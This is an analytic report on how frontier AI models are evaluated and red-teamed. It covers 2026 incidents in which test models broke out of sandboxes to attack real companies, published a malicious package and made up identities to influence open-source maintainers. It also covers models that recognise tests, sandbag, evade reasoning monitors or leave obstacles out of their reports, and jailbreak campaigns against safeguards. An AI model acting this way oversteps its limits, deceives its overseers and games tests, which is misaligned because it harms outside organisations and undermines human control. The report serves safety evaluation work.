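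In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

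Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations before its announcement, and neither had noticed the attack.

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, apart from a fourth incident it had already found in August. In that incident, which happened in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task.

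In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. But after closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran the internal model from various points in its attack, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

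Irregular was involved in other cases too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all got onto the internet and compromised outside organisations during testing with the firm. The OpenAI case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular emphasised that no model had escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' capabilities, but it makes the failure of supervision look worse.

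The UK AI Security Institute's case differed because the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet. ComplexDiscovery reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 made up identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software. The institute said that the attempts failed and that it had found no real-world harm.

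### Whether ordinary security practice would have helped

Anthropic's incidents look preventable. The models had an open path to the internet, which someone could probably have found before the test by trying to load a web page from inside the environment. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as both companies intended.

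Checking the settings would have worked much better than watching a few trial runs. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an attack on a real organisation. Four of the six runs came from the same evaluation, so some evaluations were clearly riskier than others, but nobody knew in advance which evaluation to watch.

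A specialist firm's involvement didn't prevent this. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, reports on the firm's own review of what went wrong. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew that the internet was accessible. Isolating a machine is routine work for such a firm, but the companies seem to have lacked a required check before each test and agreement about whose job it was.

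A written scope is the most familiar protection in security testing, but none of Anthropic's four prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic said in July that its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompts had made the scope clear.

Its later experiments partly support that view. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 kept attacking even as the evidence of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

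Those results come from simulations, so the models' statements that nothing was real were correct, and they could behave differently on a real network. Still, a scope rule in a prompt is weaker than one in a contract, because a human tester who breaks the rules may lose their job or face prosecution. A human tester can also phone the client when something looks wrong.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge. The company had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws, which a routine scan for known vulnerabilities wouldn't have found.

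However, an experienced red-teamer would probably have worried about Artifactory. It was one of the few things the agents could reach, and it was connected to the internet. Agents first got online through it in May by exploiting a server-side request forgery flaw, the same kind that Microsoft's testers had found in the video application. Microsoft's developers had repaired the component and also cut it off from the network, so that the next unknown flaw would do less damage. OpenAI patched and rebuilt Artifactory in early July, but agents were back on the internet within days.

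A strict stop rule might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face without anyone finding the new flaws. OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it |
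| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found that an intruder had administrator-level control of Artifactory |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |

In a penetration test, taking over a server outside the agreed scope would normally be a reason to stop and call the client. OpenAI's staff treated the compromise of Artifactory as a security incident, repaired the damage and let the evaluations resume. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response didn't understand the significance of the message board at the time. If they had kept the evaluations off until someone could explain what the agents had been doing, the July attack would probably not have happened.

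Isolation checks are of little relevance to the UK institute's case because the internet access was intentional. A test like that needs a clear scope and a person or program that can stop a run as soon as the model goes outside that scope.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted rules that penetration testers would recognise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The table gives the main changes at each company.

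| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every prompt should state the targets, permitted actions and network limits | New training teaches models to stay within their original task and permissions |
| Isolation | Cyber evaluations have no internet access by default | High-risk code runs in virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation |
| Testing the sandbox | Evaluators check the configuration every time and have the model try to escape under close supervision | OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses regularly |
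| Monitoring | Software blocks escape attempts in real time, ends the task and alerts a person | Software monitors the reasoning of the most capable models during evaluations and training with tools |
| Stopping | Evaluators end a run that goes beyond its scope | After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

Anthropic also advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the environment, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim is false, and a model may take it as evidence that whatever it finds must be simulated.

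Anthropic found a weakness in its monitoring when it ran its new tools on the old transcripts. Its live blocking software reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. But another set of monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Evaluators should therefore also monitor network traffic, since a connection to a real server is hard to dismiss as part of a simulation. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, which would have left time to intervene.

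To deal with impossible tasks, Anthropic also tells evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution, and OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop. A human penetration tester who can't get in can finish by reporting that. Capability tests have often ruled this out. AIRTBench, for instance, required models to keep trying until they found the flag or reached 100 steps.

Testers have good reason to demand persistence, because a real attacker's software will keep trying when an attempt fails. But they can let a model work for a long time without accepting every method it uses. A clear scope and a way to report failure would take little away from a test of hacking ability, and might make it more accurate by ruling out cheating. Turning on the filters that block cyberattacks, however, would again make it hard to tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it.

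OpenAI has some evidence that rules and set-up make a large difference. In experiments after the incident, giving the models ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI doesn't report how this changed the number of tasks the models solved, which would help evaluators judge whether they can use the safer set-up without underestimating what a model can do.

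Whether to allow internet access remains the most difficult choice. According to Johnson, Irregular argues that models need it for a full test of their cyber capabilities, and real attackers have it. Anthropic will consider it case by case, depending on whether the evaluators can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its declared scope. A sensible compromise would be to run most tests offline, with local copies of the software and documents they require, and to keep online runs few enough to supervise properly.

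These incidents also give product security teams a useful job that requires little retraining, which is to find the ways out of a sandbox before the model does. Microsoft's framework already calls for security red-teaming of its high-risk models, but it describes this as simulating thieves who want to steal the model's weights, the parameters that make it work. The same testers could act as an attacker inside the sandbox and try to get out.

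Some of what they found would be ordinary. On 19 July, agents got deeper into OpenAI's own systems by exploiting a recently published Linux flaw on a machine that still ran an affected version. That is much the same problem as the old copy of FFmpeg in Microsoft's video application.

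## Autonomy and loss of control

A model that attacks a network for hours has to recover from its mistakes without anyone telling it what to try next. Evaluators test that ability separately, mostly on harmless work such as repairing software. They also test whether a model can do AI research, since it could speed up the development of its successors and cause other dangers to arrive sooner. The hardest thing to test is whether a model would undermine human control, for example by hiding what it has done from its supervisors.

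### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the most widely used measure of long tasks. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, it counts as a four-hour task.

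METR then chooses the software around the model and fixes spurious failures, using a small set of practice tasks to avoid tuning the setup to the main tasks. The model attempts each main task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ]

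where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds in 94% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 80% at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1 fits all four results, giving a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. A second model with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve (*k* = 0.6) would have an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes, so the 50% horizon alone is a poor measure of reliability.

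A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model may reliably succeed at some and reliably fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

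### Measurements in late 2026

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

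Having only a few long tasks can make the interval this wide. If a suite had only ten 16-hour tasks and the curve had the same slope as in the first example, a model that solved four of them would have a horizon of about 11 hours, judging by those tasks alone. A model that solved seven would have one of about 37 hours. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much through luck.

The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data. METR's method ignores people who fail a task, although they might have needed much longer than those who succeeded. Accounting for these failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time,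 however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data therefore give a better idea of how fast models are improving than of what any one model can do.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, so the working week is best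 taken as a rough figure.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Comparing a time horizon with Microsoft's levels

Microsoft also uses human working time in its thresholds for what it calls advanced autonomy:

| Level | What the model does |
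|---|---|
| Low | Completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Completes more complex tasks by itself, including software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs help with complex errors or changes in its environment |
| High | Completes a range of generalist tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors, or completes the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level |
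| Critical | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly accelerating it |

Mythos Preview's score of sixteen hours is two working days, which looks close to the high level, and a working week looks well within that level. But Microsoft doesn't say how often a model has to succeed. The four-hour model in the example above would be medium by its 50% horizon and on the edge of low by its 80% horizon.

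The high level also refers to "generalist" tasks, while METR's are technical tasks that a computer can mostly score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The other condition for the high level is expert-level coding. An evaluator could more easily argue that a model meets this condition, but would still have to decide what counts as the vast majority of coding tasks.

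Results from real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks worth four to eight hours. A rough curve through the two October figures would put the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, far short of a working week.

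In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that the benchmark numbers don't carry over directly. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

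However, an hour represents different amounts of work in the two datasets. METR's times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, whereas a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. A job that takes the researcher two hours might take a newcomer a day.

The right measure also depends on the kind of work the feared harm involves. A hacker gets a clear signal when an attack succeeds, so a test with automatic scoring may be fairly realistic for cyberattacks. A researcher choosing a research direction gets no such signal for months. Like a product team, an evaluator should start with the threat model and pick the measure that resembles it.

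### Tests of AI research

Engineering tests such as RE-Bench, which METR used in its reviews of Amazon's models, cover only part of research, and agents do much better at some parts than others. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

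Google has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

The first threshold depends on what happened at the company as well as on the model's performance in a test. Google gives a good reason for treating its own progress as evidence of what the model can do. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, whereas someone trying to build a weapon might put far more effort into getting help from a model than Google's evaluators do.

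METR tried to measure this kind of acceleration at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times that earlier rate. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that share, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

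In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic removed most of the better evidence from the public report as confidential, so outsiders can't check it.

If a Google model had doubled Google's rate of progress, it would be hard to deny that the model had reached Google's first threshold, though it would still be far from Microsoft's critical level. METR heard that research at Anthropic advances mostly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work.

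Microsoft's critical level also has a cost condition, which may matter. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's real costs may be much lower, but it also had to pay the researchers these agents were assisting.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally that it places at its own High level for AI self-improvement, according to the OpenAI system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, didn't reach that level.

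A large technology company has useful experience here, mostly outside its red team. Its engineers use coding agents every day, and its product analysts know how to measure whether a new tool saves time, so they could help estimate how much AI speeds up work inside the company. Someone who has spent years testing chatbots for offensive content would have little to add to that estimate.

### When the harmful actor is the model

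Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a product scheme in which the Actor is always a person. This scheme doesn't fit the 2026 evaluation incidents, in which nobody asked for the attacks.

Naming the model as the Actor doesn't solve the problem. In a misuse test, a human supplies the intention, so evaluators can focus on the model's capabilities. For loss of control, they also need to know what the model tends to do when nobody asks for anything harmful. Training a model to be helpful-only may change other behaviour besides refusals, so evaluators have to study the model's tendencies in the version people will use.

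Microsoft's published position has changed slowly. Its red team raised open questions about deception and replication in January 2025. The company published the first version of its framework the next month and added loss of control in February 2026. It defines this as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the deployed model.

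As with harmful manipulation, the February 2026 framework has no thresholds for loss of control. Until Microsoft sets some, an evaluator has no basis for rating a model low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft has committed to discussing improvements to the framework at least once a year, so the next discussion is due by February 2027.

Google went further in April 2026 by setting a level based on two abilities: situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's own setting, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a model can reach the level even if no evaluator has shown that it would undermine human control.

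Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from its own employees using the model for sensitive work such as building security systems or automating AI research. Product red teams could miss this internal risk if they start only when there is a product to test, because a model that can hide its actions may endanger the company months before any customer sees it.

### Models that recognise a test

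More capable models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, and they may behave differently as a result. A red team that counts how often an image generator draws bosses as men doesn't have this problem, because the generator doesn't change its output in response to being tested.

A model that recognises tests can look much safer than it is. Suppose a model conceals a mistake in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and is always honest in those. Testers would see concealment in only 0.1% of test runs. Running more tests would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it, because the extra runs would have the same bias.

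OpenAI reported in its system card, as quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better, in some tests, at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. Testers often look in that reasoning for remarks about being tested, so a model that omits them would seem less aware than it is.

A more direct approach is to run the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the model's behaviour. Anthropic did something similar after its 2026 incidents, when it varied the clues about whether a target was real. This method can fail because a capable model may recognise that the ordinary-looking version is also a test.

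A model could also deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike a refusal, sandbagging produces an answer, which the evaluator may mistake for the model's best effort.

Testers can look for sandbagging by asking a model the same 200 questions with and without a document saying that a high score will lead to restrictions on it. If the model gets 90% right without the document and 60% right with it, the difference is far too large to be luck, and the lower score understates its ability. Equal scores would be less informative, since the model might have underperformed both times or not believed the document.

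Fine-tuning offers another check. If training on a handful of correct answers greatly improves a model's virology score, the model probably already contained that knowledge, because so few answers can't add much. Evaluators who met Microsoft's elicitation requirement through prompting and scaffolding alone would lose this check.

An unexpectedly low score doesn't prove sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some high-level biology tests, and thezvi worries that sandbagging might be part of the reason. That's possible, but OpenAI had also adjusted the model's refusals, and extra training can make a model less accurate at some things. The two-condition test would be much better evidence of sandbagging than a small drop between versions.

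### Where product experience could help

Product teams know what real use looks like, and evaluators need that knowledge to write tests that models don't recognise as tests. Real users make typing errors, change their minds halfway through and leave irrelevant files in a folder. A model may recognise a benchmark task as a test if it is unusually tidy and contains one obvious opportunity to misbehave. With proper privacy protection, a company could base its test scenarios on records of how customers use its agents.

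Microsoft's red team also has experience with long simulated conversations. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, testers played chatbot users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who said they intended to harm themselves. The team has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. The guidelines set out the scenario, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and the possible harm to the user at different levels of severity.

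The same format would suit a test of an agent's respect for human control. If an agent found somebody else's password while fixing a program, it might be acceptable to report the password and carry on without it. Using the password to finish the job would be risky, and deleting the record of having used it would be much worse. The testers would have to let the agent work for a long time in a realistic environment, because asking what it would do with a password tests only what it says.

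Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. A product team that takes accidents seriously is already partly prepared to evaluate loss of control, which may not involve an attacker.

Failures in deployed agents could also provide early warnings of control problems. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is an annoying defect for a product team, because the customer thinks a job is finished when it isn't, but it also matters for control because the model's supervisor gets an incomplete account. Reports of such failures should go both to the product team, which will often receive them first, and to people working on control.

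## Testing the safeguards of a highly capable model

OpenAI couldn't establish whether GPT-5 would meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, so it chose to act as if the model might. After a developer makes that choice, testing the model on more biology questions adds little to the case for release. The developer needs to know whether people can get past the safeguards, and product red teams already do that kind of testing.

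Product testers will also have seen many of the defences before. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes controls for severe risks and notes that some, such as classifiers and user monitoring, may also be relevant to companies that build products on another company's model.

A safeguard failure matters far more in a model that can break into a well-protected network than in one that can't, and by late 2026 at least two models could do so in a simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute disabled the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and had them attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protection. Both models took control of the research systems in every completed run. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network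 had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended, so a real company might be harder to attack.

### A safeguard test of GPT-5, step by step

Testers first choose which layer of safeguards to attack. GPT-5 had several layers for biology. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier sent conversations about biology to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for users who repeatedly sought dangerous material, and could ban their accounts.

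OpenAI measured some of these layers separately. On hard prompts from an earlier campaign by biologists, GPT-5's reasoning model gave an acceptable response 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3. The classifier recognised 96.0% of conversations about biology, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. If the layers failed independently, the share of such attacks that got through all of them would be

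(1 − 0.921) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 1.5%

But a prompt that hides its purpose from the model may also hide it from the monitor, and attackers will look for prompts that do both. OpenAI also reused the monitors from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, without testing them again for GPT-5, so the monitor figures come from that earlier product. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system as well as its parts.

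The next decision is how much time, skill and inside knowledge to give the attackers. In all, more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5. (OpenAI's system card now gives that figure, although a news report from the week of the release quoted the card as saying 9,000.) Four groups tried to get past the biological safeguards:

| Testers | Effort | What they found | OpenAI's view of the remaining layers |
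|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people with biology PhDs | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 potential jailbreaks, three of which gave practically useful information | The monitor would have blocked all three |
| Members of Gray Swan's public testing site | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports, in six groups | The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples checked, and the other two were grading errors |
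| FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security | 80 hours over a week | One possible way past the whole system, with much worse answers | OpenAI was working on some of the weaknesses |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access to the monitor's design and written reasoning | Several ways past the model's refusals, and one past every layer | The attacker would eventually have lost the account |

The testers also have to agree on what counts as a break. The biologists reported a potential jailbreak about every eight hours of work but a practically useful one only about every 127 hours, and OpenAI says none of the useful ones would have reached a user. The same campaign could therefore be reported as finding 46 breaks, three or none. The people who train the model should care about all 46, while a government official might mainly want to know whether any useful ones would have reached a user.

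Gray Swan's result is encouraging for the monitor, but 58 examples aren't many. Even if they were a random sample, catching all 58 would be statistically consistent with missing up to about 5% of such jailbreaks. The UK institute did find a jailbreak that evaded every layer.

OpenAI released GPT-5 anyway. It said it was fixing the flaw and that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alerts. It expects a biological attacker to need weeks or months of persistent requests, which would give its reviewers time to act. This prediction about the reviewers is plausible but untested. Red-teamers could test it by using ordinary accounts and recording how much they extracted before OpenAI banned them.

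Finally, the developer ranks the findings, repairs what it can and tests again. Two outside groups spent two weeks using prompt injections to attack ChatGPT's connections to other services. They reported 47 findings, and OpenAI counted ten notable issues. It updated some defences before the release and planned more work on other risks. This was ordinary product red-teaming, and OpenAI describes it in the same document as the weapons tests.

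### What Microsoft's red team reported

Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing successive versions of GPT-5. It covered 18 areas of harm in three groups. The "frontier" group included cyberattacks, help with weapons, persuasion, autonomy and deception. The second group covered content such as sexual material, misinformation and harassment. The third covered psychological harms, including emotional dependence and poor responses to people in crisis.

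One team thus used the same staff and software to test for both established and severe risks, much as Weidinger and colleagues recommend. This is good evidence that a product red team can include dangerous capabilities in its test plan, but much weaker evidence that the team measured those capabilities.

OpenAI's summary describes the frontier tests as tests of the model's capability, but the published results are mostly about its behaviour. GPT-5 usually refused to write attack code and strongly resisted generic single-message jailbreaks. Tailored attacks over several messages occasionally succeeded but took a lot of effort. The red team judged GPT-5 "qualitatively safer" than o3 on frontier harms and content, and found room for improvement in how it responded to people in distress.

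Successful attacks generally produced only moderately harmful material, comparable to what existing models produced. The summary comes no closer than this to a capability finding and gives no capability score in any of the 18 areas. The attackers might have got more harmful material from a helpful-only version of the model, but the summary doesn't mention one.

The summary doesn't give failure rates either, although nearly a million automated conversations would have been enough to estimate them precisely. An even split would have given each area about 55,000 conversations. If an area had no failures, the team could then have said with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about one in 18,000. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether "occasionally" means ten successes or 10,000.

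The results therefore support the claim that GPT-5 was hard to misuse by the standards of August 2025, but not that it lacked dangerous abilities. Microsoft hasn't published its full results, so the team may have measured more than the summary shows.

### SPLX's opposite verdict

Within five days of GPT-5's release, the AI red-teaming company SPLX called the model's performance "terrible". According to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the default version at 2.4% for security, 13.6% for safety and 1.7% for "business alignment". SPLX concluded that the model was nearly unusable for businesses without further protection.

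SPLX has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since companies that fear their models are insecure may pay for red-teaming. Microsoft sells products that use OpenAI's models, so it had an interest in a good result.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests were set up. SPLX's scores improved significantly when it gave GPT-5 better instructions, so the low figures describe a model not yet configured for a particular job. Business alignment includes whether the model refuses tasks outside its assigned field and avoids promoting competitors' products. A general assistant with no assigned field or company would almost inevitably do badly on this. SPLX also tested for data theft, which matters a great deal to businesses but isn't prominent in Microsoft's summary.

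Microsoft compared GPT-5 with earlier OpenAI models, while SPLX gave it absolute scores, so GPT-5 could have been safer than o3 and still have failed most of SPLX's attacks. But differences in set-up don't fully explain the conflicting findings, because SPLX's chief technology officer, Ante Gojsalic, also said that GPT-5 was far behind other models and no better than some open-source ones. Resolving the conflict would require running the same attacks on the same models with the same instructions and graders.

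MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argues that ad hoc jailbreak tests are hard to defend. It proposes that testers first agree on a classification of attacks so that others can reproduce the results.

OpenAI replied to SPLX that it had tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT. On OpenAI's version of the test, GPT-5's reasoning model scored at least 99.5% in every category, and the faster GPT-5 model scored between 93.4% and 97.8%. But the test used known jailbreaks, which a developer can train a model to resist. OpenAI later decided to replace the test, which gives some support to Gojsalic's suspicion that the companies had chosen a narrow set of tests.

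### Harder tests in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the replacement, a set of longer conversations based on red-teaming exercises. The simulated attacker can probe the model, adapt and escalate. OpenAI reports how often the model resists in the worst case, which is the right kind of measure for misuse. GPT-5.4 was also OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, so the results mattered more than before.

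The same card has a bias test that estimates an average. OpenAI sends the model the same request under different user names, such as Brian and Ashley, and compares the replies for harmful stereotypes. The 600 or so prompts are about ten times as likely as normal use to bring out bias, so OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate what customers will experience. Dividing a jailbreak rate by ten would make no sense, because attackers choose the hard prompts on purpose.

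In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison between companies, described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

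| Model | Universal jailbreaks found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

If each universal jailbreak was a separate attack, about 6% of the random attacks on Grok succeeded, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. This is some of the best evidence that a red-teamer's experience helps when the subject is weapons rather than hate speech. The techniques were already public, but the experts needed to know which ones work well together.

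The zeros are less informative because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood only a basic set of known techniques, and a specialist with new ones might still succeed. FAR.AI calls its tests a floor, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says the accompanying minimum standard draws only on defences that some developers already use. The prices measure how cheaply someone can get past refusals in bulk, not how much the answers would help them.

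The tracker from Gray Swan (2026) also includes a benchmark of chemical and biological capabilities, so averaging all its scores would mix what models can do with how they respond to attacks.

### One bypass of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of a single reported bypass. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against cyberattacks. A few trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

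Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, Regan (2026) described the ban as one of the most sweeping steps any government had taken over an AI model's abilities.

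*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

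Anthropic argued that if governments recalled every developer's models over narrow jailbreaks, almost all new releases would stop. That seems right, since no developer can promise that nobody will ever find one. But officials who receive such a report may not know at first whether the bypass is narrow or part of a broader weakness, and Anthropic considered the underlying model better at exploiting software than nearly all human experts. These are good reasons for a short pause, but weaker ones for an 18-day suspension.

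Blocking 99% of attempts that use one technique also reveals little about how well the safeguards block variations on it, so the retest should include attacks that the developers didn't use in training. Outside researchers could supply some. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 after the dispute.

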